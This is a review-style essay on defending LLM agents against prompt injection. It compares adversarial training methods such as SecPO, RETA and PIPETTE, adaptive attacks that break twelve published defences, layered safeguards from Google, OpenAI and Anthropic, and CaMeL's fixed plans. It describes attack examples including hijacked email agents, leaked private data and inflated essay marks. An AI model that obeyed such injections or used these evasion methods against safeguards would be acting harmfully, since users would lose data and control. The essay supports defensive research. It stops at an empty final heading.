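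The tests with Genetic and TAP are not fully independent of the training, because both methods, like PAIR, have one LLM rewrite injections in response to scores. PISmith works differently, so it is a better test of whether the model learned something general, and SecPO did best against it. But PISmith had only ten attempts per case, and because it learns from its successes, it learns little when few of its attacks succeed.

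### Separating the attacks from the loss

Training on optimised attacks lowered the attack success rate (ASR) more than changing the loss did. With the DPO loss unchanged, it cut the average ASR across the three adaptive attacks from 89.6% to 28.2%. Switching to the SecPO loss then cut it to 10.5%. The relative reductions are closer, at 3.2-fold and 2.7-fold.

The fairer figure for judging whether adversarial training works is therefore 28.2%. The rest of the improvement came from a better loss function, which a developer could also use with template attacks. Chen and colleagues didn't include that combination in their comparison, so it's unclear how well it would work against these three attacks. The share of the improvement credited to each change also depends on the order in which they added the two.

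The new loss may also protect the model's usefulness. On AlpacaEval2, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference set, the score fell from 24.0% to 19.4% when the researchers added optimised attacks with DPO, but returned to 23.7% with SecPO. The drop isn't visible in the average utility. The margins of error overlap, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Chen and colleagues also tried two attacks that need access to the model's internals, which they consider outside the threat they defend against. Using the SecPO loss instead of DPO lowered GCG's success rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, but the success rate of the other attack, which imitates the markers between parts of the prompt, rose from 9.7% to 10.6%.

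### Conditions and remaining attacks

SecPO assumes that the application labels text as trusted or untrusted before the model sees it. This is easy for an essay grader, since everything the student wrote can be labelled untrusted. Labelling is harder for an email agent. The paper gives an email from someone the user knows as an example of trusted input, but an attacker may have taken over that person's account, or the person may have forwarded a malicious message.

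Even with correct labels, if a user asks the agent to deal with whatever a colleague's email requests, it has to follow some instructions in the email and not others. SecPO trains the model to ignore all injected instructions. Following them only when they fit the user's request is a separate goal, according to Chen and colleagues, and nobody can yet achieve it reliably.

The experiments also ran without reasoning, the text a model generates to work through a problem before it answers. Llama-3.1-8B has no reasoning mode, and the researchers disabled it on the larger model they trained with the stored attacks. Most leading models now reason by default, so the main results don't cover the way people usually run them. The high cost of adaptive testing also kept the researchers from checking how much the results depend on their training settings.

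They read 147 successful attacks on that larger model to see what still gets through. The attacks often presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's own task. In 75 of the 140 attacks from DTaP, a benchmark of agent tasks in many domains, the agent also completed the user's task. Such attacks are harder to notice because the user gets the expected result and has no obvious reason to check what else the agent did.

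Chen and colleagues expect attackers to go further and stop giving instructions at all. For example, a false bug report could lead a coding agent to decide for itself that it needs to install a malicious package. Training a model to ignore instructions in data doesn't obviously help, because the agent is supposed to use the facts it finds there.

### Whether anyone had done it before

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported success with adversarial training against prompt injection, using a method called RETA. The SecPO paper appeared four months later, so its statement that "no one in the literature has reported success" with such training is wrong as it stands.

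RETA uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker LLM against a frozen, undefended model, and stores every injection that works. It then trains the defended model on these injections, also with reinforcement learning. The model is rewarded for completing the user's task, for not completing the attacker's, and for writing out whether its next action follows from what the user asked. He et al. reason that an attacker can reword an injection endlessly but can't change the user's request.

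They tested two small models, one of them Llama-3.1-8B, on 40 AgentDojo cases with six adaptive attacks. No attack succeeded more than 10% of the time, and the two models' average attack success rates were 2.92% and 3.75%, or seven and nine successes out of 240. These rates are low, but the test was small, and the results aren't directly comparable with SecPO's because the tasks and attacks differ.

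An earlier experiment in the same paper did much worse. He and colleagues added attacks from a reinforcement-learning attacker to a set of templates and trained a model on the mixture in the ordinary way. The ASR of one unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The Genetic search still succeeded in 40.0% of cases, and the model completed only 49.5% of its ordinary tasks, down from 61.9% before any defence. The generated attacks had clustered around two templates.

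Adding written reasoning to the training examples cut the Genetic search's success rate to 27.5% and brought utility back up to 54.6%. SecPO's experiments don't include such reasoning, so the two methods may complement each other.

The SecPO paper uses the term "offline AT" for its own training of a larger model on stored attacks. It therefore can't exclude RETA from adversarial training on the grounds that RETA's attacks never adapt to the model as it improves, though a stricter definition could.

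*LocalAlign* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a weaker counterexample. It was inspired by adversarial training but avoids searching for strong injections, which it calls "prohibitively expensive". Instead, it trains the model to avoid wrong answers that are closer to the right one. If the right answer to a question about a weather forecast is "True", a template might inject an unrelated sum whose answer, 98, is easy to tell apart from it. LocalAlign has an LLM write a related question whose answer is "False", and gives more weight in training to the closest pairs of answers.

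On questions about scientific papers, Gong and colleagues' defence cut the success rate of handwritten attacks from 45.0% with Meta-SecAlign to 7.0%, and from 56.0% to 9.0% when the attacks took account of the defence. They report success rates below 10% in most of their settings, including some with GCG. They didn't test the defence against a search with hundreds of attempts, where Meta-SecAlign failed badly.

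PIPETTE, which He and colleagues published a month after SecPO, describes combining automated attacks with adversarial training as "common practice" in both industry and research. A common practice need not have published successes, and SecPO acknowledges that companies use such methods at scale without releasing them. SecPO also cites two open attempts, CoER, the co-training method of Zhang and colleagues, and ARLAS, for which it reports an improvement of about 1% on AgentDojo's static attacks.

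SecPO's novelty is narrower than Chen and colleagues claim. Its Llama training run repeats a text search against the model's current weights for every batch. They also released the code, the model and the optimised attacks, so other researchers can attack the model.

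## The case that attackers who adapt will keep getting through

Anyone can now download the SecPO model and search for injections that beat it. Its developers could respond by training a new version, but attackers could then do the same with that one. Nasr and colleagues criticise current defences on the basis that the defender commits to a system first and the attacker studies it before acting. They apply the computer security standard that a defence must withstand attackers who know how it works and have plenty of computing power. By that standard, a defence that fails against even one kind of adaptive attack isn't robust.

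### Why it helps to move second

The min-max formula for adversarial training has the same order. The defender chooses the weights θ, and the attacker then chooses the injection δ that does the most damage to a model with those weights. For any loss *L*:

$$\max_{\delta}\,\min_{\theta}\,L(\theta,\delta)\;\le\;\min_{\theta}\,\max_{\delta}\,L(\theta,\delta)$$

On the left-hand side, the attacker commits first and the defender trains in response, while the right-hand side reverses that order. The loss on the right is never smaller, so the attacker never does worse by moving second. A static benchmark is closer to the left-hand side, because developers can see its attacks before they build the defence.

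The inequality doesn't show that the attacker wins. If some set of weights resisted every injection, attackers would gain nothing by studying the model first. Cryptographers publish their ciphers, and attackers still can't break the good ones because doing so would take more computation than anyone has. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence could be secure in this way. Their case therefore needs a second premise, that nobody knows how to find such weights for an LLM or how to check that they have.

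The main support for this premise is that the set of possible injections has no useful boundary. With images, the limit on pixel changes gives the defender a definite set of attacks to prove a model safe against. Two injections with the same goal, however, may have no words in common. Nasr and colleagues add that attackers' goals are open-ended, so real attacks will always include some unlike those in the training data. Tests can therefore show that a defence is broken, but not that it is secure.

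This is a good argument against trusting a certificate based on tests. It doesn't prove that every model has a weakness an attacker can find with reasonable effort. Researchers have to attack real defences to find out whether that is true.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences in October 2025. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection and two to stop jailbreaks. For each defence, the researchers picked the type of attack they thought most likely to work.

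One attack on AgentDojo was a search of up to 800 queries on each of 80 cases. For most of the other benchmarks, the attacker was an LLM trained by reinforcement learning, with 32 sessions of five attempts per case. A competition on AgentDojo tasks also drew more than 500 participants, with $20,000 in prizes.

The table gives the success rates of the automated attacks. Each range covers four underlying models, except the one for RPO, which covers two types of attack.

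| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 47–99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 69–100% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised prompt against jailbreaks | 96–98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on injection templates | Every case tested |
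| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on injection templates | 96% |
| Protect AI | Screens text with a small classifier | 81–94% |
| PromptGuard | Screens text with a small classifier | 75–99% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a small classifier | 49–71% |
| Model Armor | Screens text with Google's proprietary filter | 56–90% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops an LLM from repeating a secret | Every case tested |
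| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares its actions | 71–95% |

Most of the defences barely slowed the search. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 13 queries with no defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. PIGuard was the most resistant, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

GPT-5 Mini had the lowest figure in every range across the four models. The paper's statement that its search beat Spotlighting more than 95% of the time is true of the other three models, but the figure for GPT-5 Mini was 47%. With no added defence, GPT-5 Mini resisted every static attack in the benchmark, but the search still succeeded against it in 75% of cases. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would bring the rates on GPT-5 Mini up to those on the other models, but they didn't test this.

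Human participants together succeeded in all 29 scenarios that they and the search both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the participants, since up to several hundred people worked on each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Still, the participants found working attacks in every scenario where the search failed, so a failed search is weak evidence that no attack exists.

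The attackers in these experiments got much more feedback than a stranger who emails somebody's agent. The search received each detector's confidence score, and competition participants could watch the agent's actions as it worked. A stranger can get some of this information by practising on their own copy of the same product, if they can obtain one and it behaves like the target.

### The gap between static and adaptive results

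In their June 2026 paper on RETA, He and colleagues measured how misleading static tests can be. They tested seven defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, against five static attacks and six adaptive ones. For each defence, they recorded the highest success rate among the static attacks and the highest among the adaptive ones.

| Defence | Highest static ASR | Highest adaptive ASR |
|---|---|---|
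| None | 46.2% | 57.5% |
| Spotlighting | 45.7% | 52.5% |
| Data Sentinel | 33.6% | 50.0% |
| PromptGuard | 31.2% | 57.5% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 25.5% | 27.5% |
| MELON | 6.0% | 30.0% |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% |
| Average of the seven defences | 21.7% | 41.8% |

The average nearly doubled, but the change varied widely between defences. Prompt Sandwiching did about as badly against adaptive attacks as against static ones. The three defences with the best static results did much worse against adaptive attacks. PIGuard, which a developer could reasonably have chosen from the static results, went from one of the best to little better than no defence.

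The two columns don't cover the same cases. He and colleagues ran the static attacks on 420 cases, but ran the adaptive attacks on only 40 because they are resource-intensive. They chose those 40 because at least one simple attack had already succeeded against the undefended model on each. The attack success rate for the undefended model rose by 11.3 points between the columns, so some of the 20.1-point average rise probably comes from easier cases, or from attacks that are stronger against any model. This seems unlikely to explain all of PIGuard's rise from 5.7% to 50.0%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average for the seven defences rose by 11.5 points.

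The adaptive results aren't upper limits either. Meta-SecAlign's 25.0% comes from a search of up to 200 attempts against a 4-billion-parameter model. Nasr and colleagues reached 96% with up to 800 attempts against the 70-billion-parameter version.

### Models trained on fixed attacks

Nasr and colleagues conclude that the training-based defences they tested offer essentially no protection against adaptive attackers. They broke StruQ and Circuit Breakers in every case they tried. On AgentDojo, their attacks succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 96% of the time, while Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported 2% with static attacks.

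Their second conclusion is more favourable to adversarial training. They compare these defences to early work on image classifiers, where training on weak or precomputed attacks also failed once attackers adapted. They write that the classifiers became meaningfully robust only when attacks were optimised inside the training loop, and even then only "for the space of attacks used during optimization".

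SecPO later tried this kind of training on an LLM. The paper describes all three of its training-based defences as using a mixture of simple rules and optimised attacks, but StruQ and Meta-SecAlign trained on templates. Their failure is therefore good evidence against training on fixed attacks, but little evidence about training on attacks that keep adapting to the model.

Two later papers support the same point about fixed attacks. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) tested the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign on some of the hardest AgentDojo tasks. Five of six template attacks never succeeded, and the sixth succeeded 3.1% of the time. Their method, AutoInject, which trains a small attacker LLM by reinforcement learning with up to 260 queries per case, succeeded 21.9% of the time. These percentages match one and seven successes out of 32, so the rates are very uncertain.

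AutoInject's rate is far below the 96% that Nasr and colleagues reached on the same model, but AutoInject was tested on harder tasks with a smaller budget. Its only feedback was whether the attacker's task and the user's task had succeeded, while Nasr and colleagues' search also had access to the agent's output. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr argue that learned attacks fall outside the training distribution of any defence built on a fixed set of attacks. Their results support this for Meta-SecAlign, although the model still resisted most of AutoInject's attacks.

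In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) got a much higher success rate against the 8-billion-parameter version. They trained their attacker LLM on 100 question-answering examples and tested it on 13 benchmarks, 12 of which it had not been trained on. On average, a single attempt succeeded 87% of the time, and at least one of ten attempts succeeded in almost every case. Two handwritten attacks succeeded 4% and 7% of the time on average.

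The search attack TAP averaged an 11% success rate in the same tests. In the SecPO experiments, TAP had up to 800 attempts per case and succeeded against an 8-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign 84.6% of the time. The benchmarks differ, but the contrast suggests that a short adaptive test can be nearly as misleading as a static one.

### How far training on adaptive attacks answers the argument

A defender can reply that most of the defences Nasr and colleagues broke were never trained on adaptive attacks. Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and MELON involve no training. The three small classifiers were trained on known injections and jailbreaks, and StruQ and Meta-SecAlign were trained on templates. It isn't surprising that an attacker who searches for new attacks can beat these defences.

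The SecPO results support this reply. The same type of search succeeded in 89.1% of cases against Meta-SecAlign but only 12.3% against SecPO. The success rates above 90% in *The Attacker Moves Second* are therefore a poor guide to how a model will perform after training on strong attacks.

However, the reply doesn't apply to two of the 12 defences. RPO optimises its prompt against automatically generated attacks, and Data Sentinel trains its detector with a min-max objective meant to prepare it for adaptive injections. Both failed almost completely. They are also the closest of the 12 to AEGIS, which uses generated attacks to improve a detection prompt.

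These two failures show that generating attacks during development isn't enough, but they don't show why the defences failed. The search used in training may have been too weak, or the design may have had a flaw that training couldn't fix, such as Data Sentinel's reliance on a secret. In addition, RPO targets jailbreaks, which are a different problem. AEGIS might do better, but its test on student essays included no adaptive attacker.

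The reply also doesn't explain why some attacks still succeeded. Attacks on SecPO succeeded in 12.3% of cases, or about 126 of 1,024. RETA's worst result on Qwen3-4B was a 7.5% attack success rate, or three of 40, against a search limited to 200 attempts. In both papers, the people who built the defence also ran the attacks.

Meta-SecAlign's history is a reason for caution about such results, though SecPO has already faced much harder tests than Meta-SecAlign had at its release. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may defeat their model. Nasr and colleagues warn developers not to treat any particular automated attack as the target. A defence could become good at resisting one search method while remaining open to others.

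### What repeated attempts add up to

A success rate of 12.3% after 800 attempts raises the question of what would happen after 8,000. The simplest model assumes that every attempt has the same probability *p* of success and that attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is then:

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The chance that at least one attack succeeds grows quickly with the number of attempts, even when *p*, the chance of success on each attempt, is tiny. If *p* is one in 1,000, an attacker has a 55% chance of succeeding at least once in 800 attempts. Keeping that chance below 1% would require *p* to be below about one in 80,000. Testers would have to see around 240,000 failed attacks in a row to be 95% confident that *p* was that low. Published tests that make one attempt on each of a few hundred cases are far too small to show this.

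The formula also gives *p* from a measured success rate. If all 1,024 SecPO cases were equally hard, a success rate of 12.3% after 800 attempts would mean that *p* was about 0.016%, or one in 6,100. With *p* that low, the attacker would still succeed in 73% of cases after 8,000 attempts, and in more with further attempts.

But some cases are harder than others, because the attacker's goals vary in how close they are to what the user asked for and how many correct steps they need. Against the 8-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign, Yin and colleagues' single-attempt success rate ranged from 61% to 97% across benchmarks.

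The table compares two imaginary defences with the same result after 800 attempts. With the first, every case has the same small *p*. With the second, 12.3% of cases have a *p* of 1% and the rest can't be broken at all.

| Attempts per case | All cases equally hard | A few weak cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.12% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 7.8% |
| 800 | 12.3% | 12.3% |
| 8,000 | 73% | 12.3% |

A single ASR@800 figure can't distinguish between these two defences, even though further attempts would eventually break most cases under one and no more cases under the other. For a given average *p*, variation between cases always lowers the share that the attacker breaks in many attempts, because extra attempts are wasted on weak cases that are already broken and on strong cases that won't break.

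The available evidence is closer to the second column. Chen and colleagues also ran the 800-attempt search against the larger model they had trained on stored attacks, and it succeeded in seven of 80 AgentDojo cases. If all 80 cases had been equally hard, the median success would have come after about 390 attempts, but it came after 96. Because the search learns from earlier attempts, later ones should be more likely to succeed, which makes the early successes even harder to explain unless some cases were easier to attack than others. Seven successes are too few to estimate the pattern precisely.

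Yin and colleagues' results on GPT-5-nano show the same thing with only ten attempts per case. A single attempt succeeded 24% of the time on AgentDojo. Ten attempts broke 38% of cases, though they would have broken about 94% if the attempts had been independent and the cases equally hard. In the cases that the attacker broke, 63% of its attempts worked on average, perhaps partly because all ten came from the same attacker LLM and so resembled each other. Nasr and colleagues similarly found that their search usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries.

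Limiting the number of attempts therefore helps less than the simple formula suggests. If all cases were equally hard, blocking every attacker after 100 attempts would have cut the success rate in the AgentDojo test from 8.8% to about 1.1%. But at least four of the seven successes came within the first 100 attempts, so the rate would still have been at least 5%. An attacker who can choose among many users or tasks can also look for the weak cases.

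An attacker who has stopped making progress may also do better with a different method than with more attempts. Yin and colleagues tested whether 38% was GPT-5-nano's real limit by retraining the attacker on a wider range of tasks. The attacker's success rate with ten attempts on AgentDojo rose to 75%. Some of the cases that had survived the first attacker were therefore unsafe. When one attacker's success rate levels off, the defence may still have many weaknesses that another attacker could find.

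## The case for treating training as one layer of defence

Any defence may always have weaknesses that nobody has found, so it makes sense to treat adversarial training as one layer among several. Training makes successful injections rarer, and other safeguards can stop some of the rest or limit the harm they do.

David C compares an LLM to a "confused deputy", a security term for a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers LLMs "inherently confusable". Adversarial training only reduces the likelihood of a successful attack, so developers should also limit the damage such an attack can do. Some applications may not suit an LLM because they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

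### How much training helped Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on optimised attacks and tested it with and without another safeguard. The team simulated many conversations in which Gemini used tools while private information was in its context, then searched for injections that made the model leak that information. For each injection that worked, they generated a good response by adding a warning to the prompt. They then fine-tuned the model on the responses that carried on with the user's request, and also used some reinforcement learning.

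In these attacks, the attacker wants one injection that works on as many people as possible, so the success rate is the share of 500 test conversations in which that injection works. ASR@800 instead measures attacks in which the attacker tailors an injection to each case. Finding a very effective general injection against Gemini 2.0 with no defences cost less than $10.

The table shows how often the best injection from each attack leaked a passport number by sending an email or creating a calendar event. TAP and Actor Critic write injections in ordinary language, while Beam Search adds random-looking tokens. The training data included attacks that used the email tool but none that used the calendar tool.

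| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell from 89% to 42%. Nearly all Beam Search attacks stopped working, but attacks in ordinary language often still succeeded, and TAP remained almost as effective when it used the calendar tool.

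Shi and colleagues then put a warning against revealing private information at the end of the prompt, after the untrusted text. They tested it against TAP in the calendar scenario, which had the worst result in the table. With the warning, the attack succeeded 10.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. Combining the warning with adversarial training worked better than either defence alone, but the warning accounted for most of the reduction in attack success. The two models differ in more than their adversarial training, so training may not explain the whole gap between them.

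The warning could be hard to use in a real product, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, because users sometimes want an agent to share their private information, for example with an airline. Even a rate of 6.2% is high for an injection that the attacker can reuse. If 10,000 people had such an agent read the same malicious message in similar circumstances, about 620 of them would lose their data.

Supporters of layered defence also argue that training makes attacks take more effort. The evidence is mixed when effort is measured in queries. TAP's best calendar injection took 4,320 queries to find on Gemini 2.0 and 2,160 on Gemini 2.5, although the Gemini 2.5 injection worked slightly less often. Actor Critic's best email injection took 540 queries on Gemini 2.0 and 1,560 on Gemini 2.5. The clearer benefit is that attackers achieve less for their effort.

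Shi and colleagues report that adversarial training didn't noticeably harm Gemini 2.5 Flash's general abilities. The model scored about as well as other leading models of the time on a public chatbot leaderboard. A defence that barely affects users is worth adding as one layer even if it stops only some attacks.

### Training again after each new attack

OpenAI repeats adversarial training as it discovers new attacks. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker LLM trained by reinforcement learning against OpenAI's browser agent. Before choosing an injection, the attacker can test drafts in a simulator and read a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI doesn't show that reasoning to outsiders, so its attacker has an advantage over outside attackers.

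One attack put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI trains the agent against attacks like this and uses them to improve its monitoring, the safety instructions in the prompt and the system-level safeguards.

This partly addresses the problem that attackers move second. A company that runs its own model can keep replacing it, and may find an attack before anyone else. Success depends on whether the company's search covers the attacks that outsiders would find. The post gives no attack success rates from before or after an update, so it is hard to judge how much each round achieves.

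OpenAI writes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It advises users to keep its agent logged out of websites where possible and to give it narrow instructions. The agent also asks for confirmation before some actions, such as buying something or sending an email. A confirmation can stop an attack that has completely fooled the model, if the user reads it carefully.

### Success rates with and without other safeguards

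Anthropic has published figures on how much its other safeguards add to the model's own resistance. In a post about its Chrome extension, Anthropic describes rewarding Claude during training for refusing to follow prompt injections in simulated web pages. Separate classifiers scan untrusted content for injections and change how the model behaves when they find one. The company also employs people to attack the system and reports that they consistently find more creative attacks than automated methods do.

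The table combines figures from that post with results for later models. VentureBeat reported the result for computer use, where the agent operates software through its graphical interface. The last three rows come from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model and setting | How the test counts success | Model alone | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
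| Opus 4.5, browser | Share of attempts, with 100 per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | Any success by the 200th attempt | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6, browser | Share of 148 cases | 80.4% | 7.4% |
| Sonnet 4.6, browser | Share of 148 cases | 55.4% | 4.1% |
| Mythos Preview, browser | Share of 148 cases | 0.7% | 0% |

The rows count success in different ways, so the table doesn't show that Opus 4.6 was ten times easier to attack than Opus 4.5. The comparison within each row is more useful. An attack has to get past both the model and the safeguards, so:

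$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{fools model})\times P(\text{passes safeguards}\mid\text{fools model})$$

For Opus 4.5, the safeguards cut the attack success rate from 8.0% to 1.4%, so 17.5% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked still got through.

The second factor can rise when the attacker looks for injections that get past both layers. In the computer-use test, the safeguards lowered the success rate after 200 attempts by only about a quarter. The different setting may explain part of this, since Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test without safeguards. Still, a classifier is also a model that has to recognise attacks, so adding one doesn't remove the problem that Nasr and colleagues demonstrated.

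Mythos Preview is a challenge to the layered view. On its own, it resisted browser attacks better than Opus 4.6 did with every safeguard switched on. More recent models have also done well:

- **Claude Fable 5** had a 0.41% success rate against adaptive attacks on coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario, according to Digital Applied (2026). The figure for Opus 4.8 was 2.09%.
- **Claude Opus 5** resisted the attacks in all 129 browser scenarios, as The Decoder reported. On a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 2.8% for Fable 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

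These figures predate the models in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). They also don't show how much of the improvement came from training against injections rather than other changes to the models.

If models keep improving like this, fewer attacks will be left for the other layers to stop. But zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3% (at 95% confidence), even if real attackers used the same methods as the test. Anthropic wrote of an earlier model that a 1% success rate was a meaningful risk. It currently warns users of its Chrome extension that letting Claude use websites "still carries inherent risks".

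### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Unlike training, a system-level defence can use ordinary code to block an action whatever the model outputs. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When an LLM reads something from another party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. For example, an agent that has just read a stranger's email shouldn't be able to send messages from the user's account, because the user wouldn't let the stranger do so.

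Willison also described a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an injection, collect the user's private data and send it to the attacker. Meta's "rule of two" limits an agent to two of the three in a session unless a human approves.

These rules aren't complete defences. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026), the security researcher Ariel Fogel points out that some attacks work with only two of the three properties. Fogel, who works for a security company, also describes failures in the safeguards themselves. Some attacks were easier because the commands they needed were already on an approved list, and in others the agent's output changed the boundaries of the sandbox meant to contain it.

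Such failures show that a system-level defence is only as good as its design. But a programmer can often find the exact mistake and fix it, whereas retraining a model against one attack gives much less assurance about the next.

### CaMeL and plans fixed in advance

CaMeL, a 2025 design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, applies this idea to a whole agent. It is meant to keep control of the agent separate from untrusted data. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads the untrusted data but can't use any tools.

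Suppose a user asks for a summary of today's unread emails. The first model writes a plan to fetch the emails, pass them to the second model and display the result. If one email contains an injected instruction to forward the user's tax documents, the second model may treat it as genuine. But the second model can't send anything and the plan has no step for sending email, so the attacker can at most corrupt the summary.

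The strongest argument for this protection is that it doesn't depend on recognising the attack. An attacker who ran 8,000 searches instead of 800 still couldn't add a step to the plan, whereas adversarial training offers no comparable guarantee.

The guarantee covers less when the plan has to use something from the data. If the user asks the agent to send a report to the address in a colleague's email, the plan legitimately includes sending the report. An attacker who can edit that email can change the address without changing the plan. Preventing this requires a further rule about which addresses are acceptable, or confirmation from the user.

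Some useful requests don't allow a fixed plan. A user might ask an agent to open a customer's complaint and do whatever is needed to resolve it. The right steps depend on the complaint, so the first model can't list them in advance. The developer can refuse such requests, ask the user to approve each step, or let untrusted text change the plan, which gives up part of the protection.

### Comparing CaMeL with a trained model

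He and colleagues compared CaMeL with their own adversarially trained model, PIPETTE, on AgentDojo. They tested each of five static attacks on 420 cases and measured benign utility on 97 tasks with no attack.

| Model and measure | No defence | CaMeL | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, average static ASR | 33.29% | 1.71% | 0.48% |
| Qwen3-4B, utility under attack | 44.48% | 37.05% | 57.86% |
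| Qwen3-4B, benign utility | 61.86% | 57.73% | 64.95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, average static ASR | 13.48% | 1.33% | 0.43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, utility under attack | 33.05% | 27.95% | 39.05% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, benign utility | 40.21% | 41.24% | 41.24% |

On Qwen3-4B, the attacks succeeded 36 times out of 2,100 against CaMeL and 10 times against PIPETTE. Without attacks, CaMeL completed 56 of the 97 tasks and PIPETTE completed 63. He and colleagues say CaMeL completed fewer because it blocks legitimate actions that depend on the untrusted data. This difference is small, though, and it disappears on Llama-3.1-8B. The gap is much larger under attack, where PIPETTE completed over half of the users' tasks on Qwen3-4B and CaMeL completed just over a third.

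The comparison favours the trained model in one important way, because He et al. ran their adaptive attacks only against trained models, not against CaMeL. On static attacks, even Meta-SecAlign did nearly as well as PIPETTE. Adaptive attacks should raise the success rate against CaMeL less than the rate against the trained model, because a better injection still can't add a step to a fixed plan. They might raise it somewhat, since the 36 successful attacks show that attackers can already achieve some goals despite CaMeL.

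Both models in the comparison are also small. CaMeL needs a model that can write a correct program from a short request, so a stronger model might lose fewer tasks. A developer could also combine the two defences by using an adversarially trained model to do the reading inside CaMeL. That model would be harder to trick into giving a false summary, and the fixed plan would still limit the damage if it failed.

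### Applications whose output is a judgement

Isolation protects an essay grader much less. The model that reads the essay needs no tools and outputs only a mark. A student who inflates that mark has achieved the attack's whole aim without triggering any forbidden action. The same is true of David C's example of an LLM that scores job applicants' CVs.

System-level rules can still contain the attack. If the application grades each essay in a separate request, with no access to other students' work, an injection can affect only its author's mark. Code can also reject anything that isn't a number within the allowed range. But if an injection produces an undeserved 9 out of 10, no simple rule can detect it.

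David C recommends monitoring as another layer, because attackers usually have to refine an injection and their failed attempts may show up in the logs. This should work better for an email agent than for a grader, because students who practise on their own copy of the model leave no failed attempts in the university's logs.

A grader's safety therefore depends mostly on recognising injections, through a detection prompt or a trained model, and on people checking the marks. An email agent can rely much more on limits to its actions. If those limits are tight, the same model error rate matters less for the agent than for the grader.

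## Whether more generated attacks give more protection

In three of the four comparisons in PIPETTE (He et al., November 2026), the generator that found more working attacks produced the weaker defence. If every extra working attack instead made the trained model a little safer, developers could increase protection by using more computing time, and it would be easy to argue that adversarial training scales.

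### Two generators compared

The two generators were PISmith, the attacker LLM from Yin and colleagues, and RL-Hammer, from *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025). Both learn by reinforcement learning and are meant for testing defences. He and colleagues trained each for 250 steps against an undefended model, on 560 tasks from AgentDyn, a benchmark of shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks for agents. They kept every injection that worked at any point during training.

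On Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks at least once and yielded 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and yielded 4,282, although it made twice as many attempts. The results were much closer on Llama-3.1-8B, where PISmith broke 27.32% of the tasks and yielded 1,783 injections, while RL-Hammer broke 25.18% and yielded 1,671.

The researchers then retrained each model on each collection in two ways. For supervised fine-tuning, they recorded the undefended model's actions on a clean task and trained the model to repeat them with an injection present. For reinforcement learning, the model attempted the task with the injection present and received a reward only if it finished the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

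They tested the retrained models on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three attacks not used in training. ChatInject is a static attack, while TAP and Genetic are searches that make about 250 attempts per task. The table gives the worst-case ASR, which is the highest of the three.

| Model and retraining method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11 tasks) | 47.5% (19 tasks) |
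| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 15.0% (6 tasks) | 12.5% (5 tasks) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10 tasks) | 27.5% (11 tasks) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning | 15.0% (6 tasks) | 20.0% (8 tasks) |

### How strong the result is

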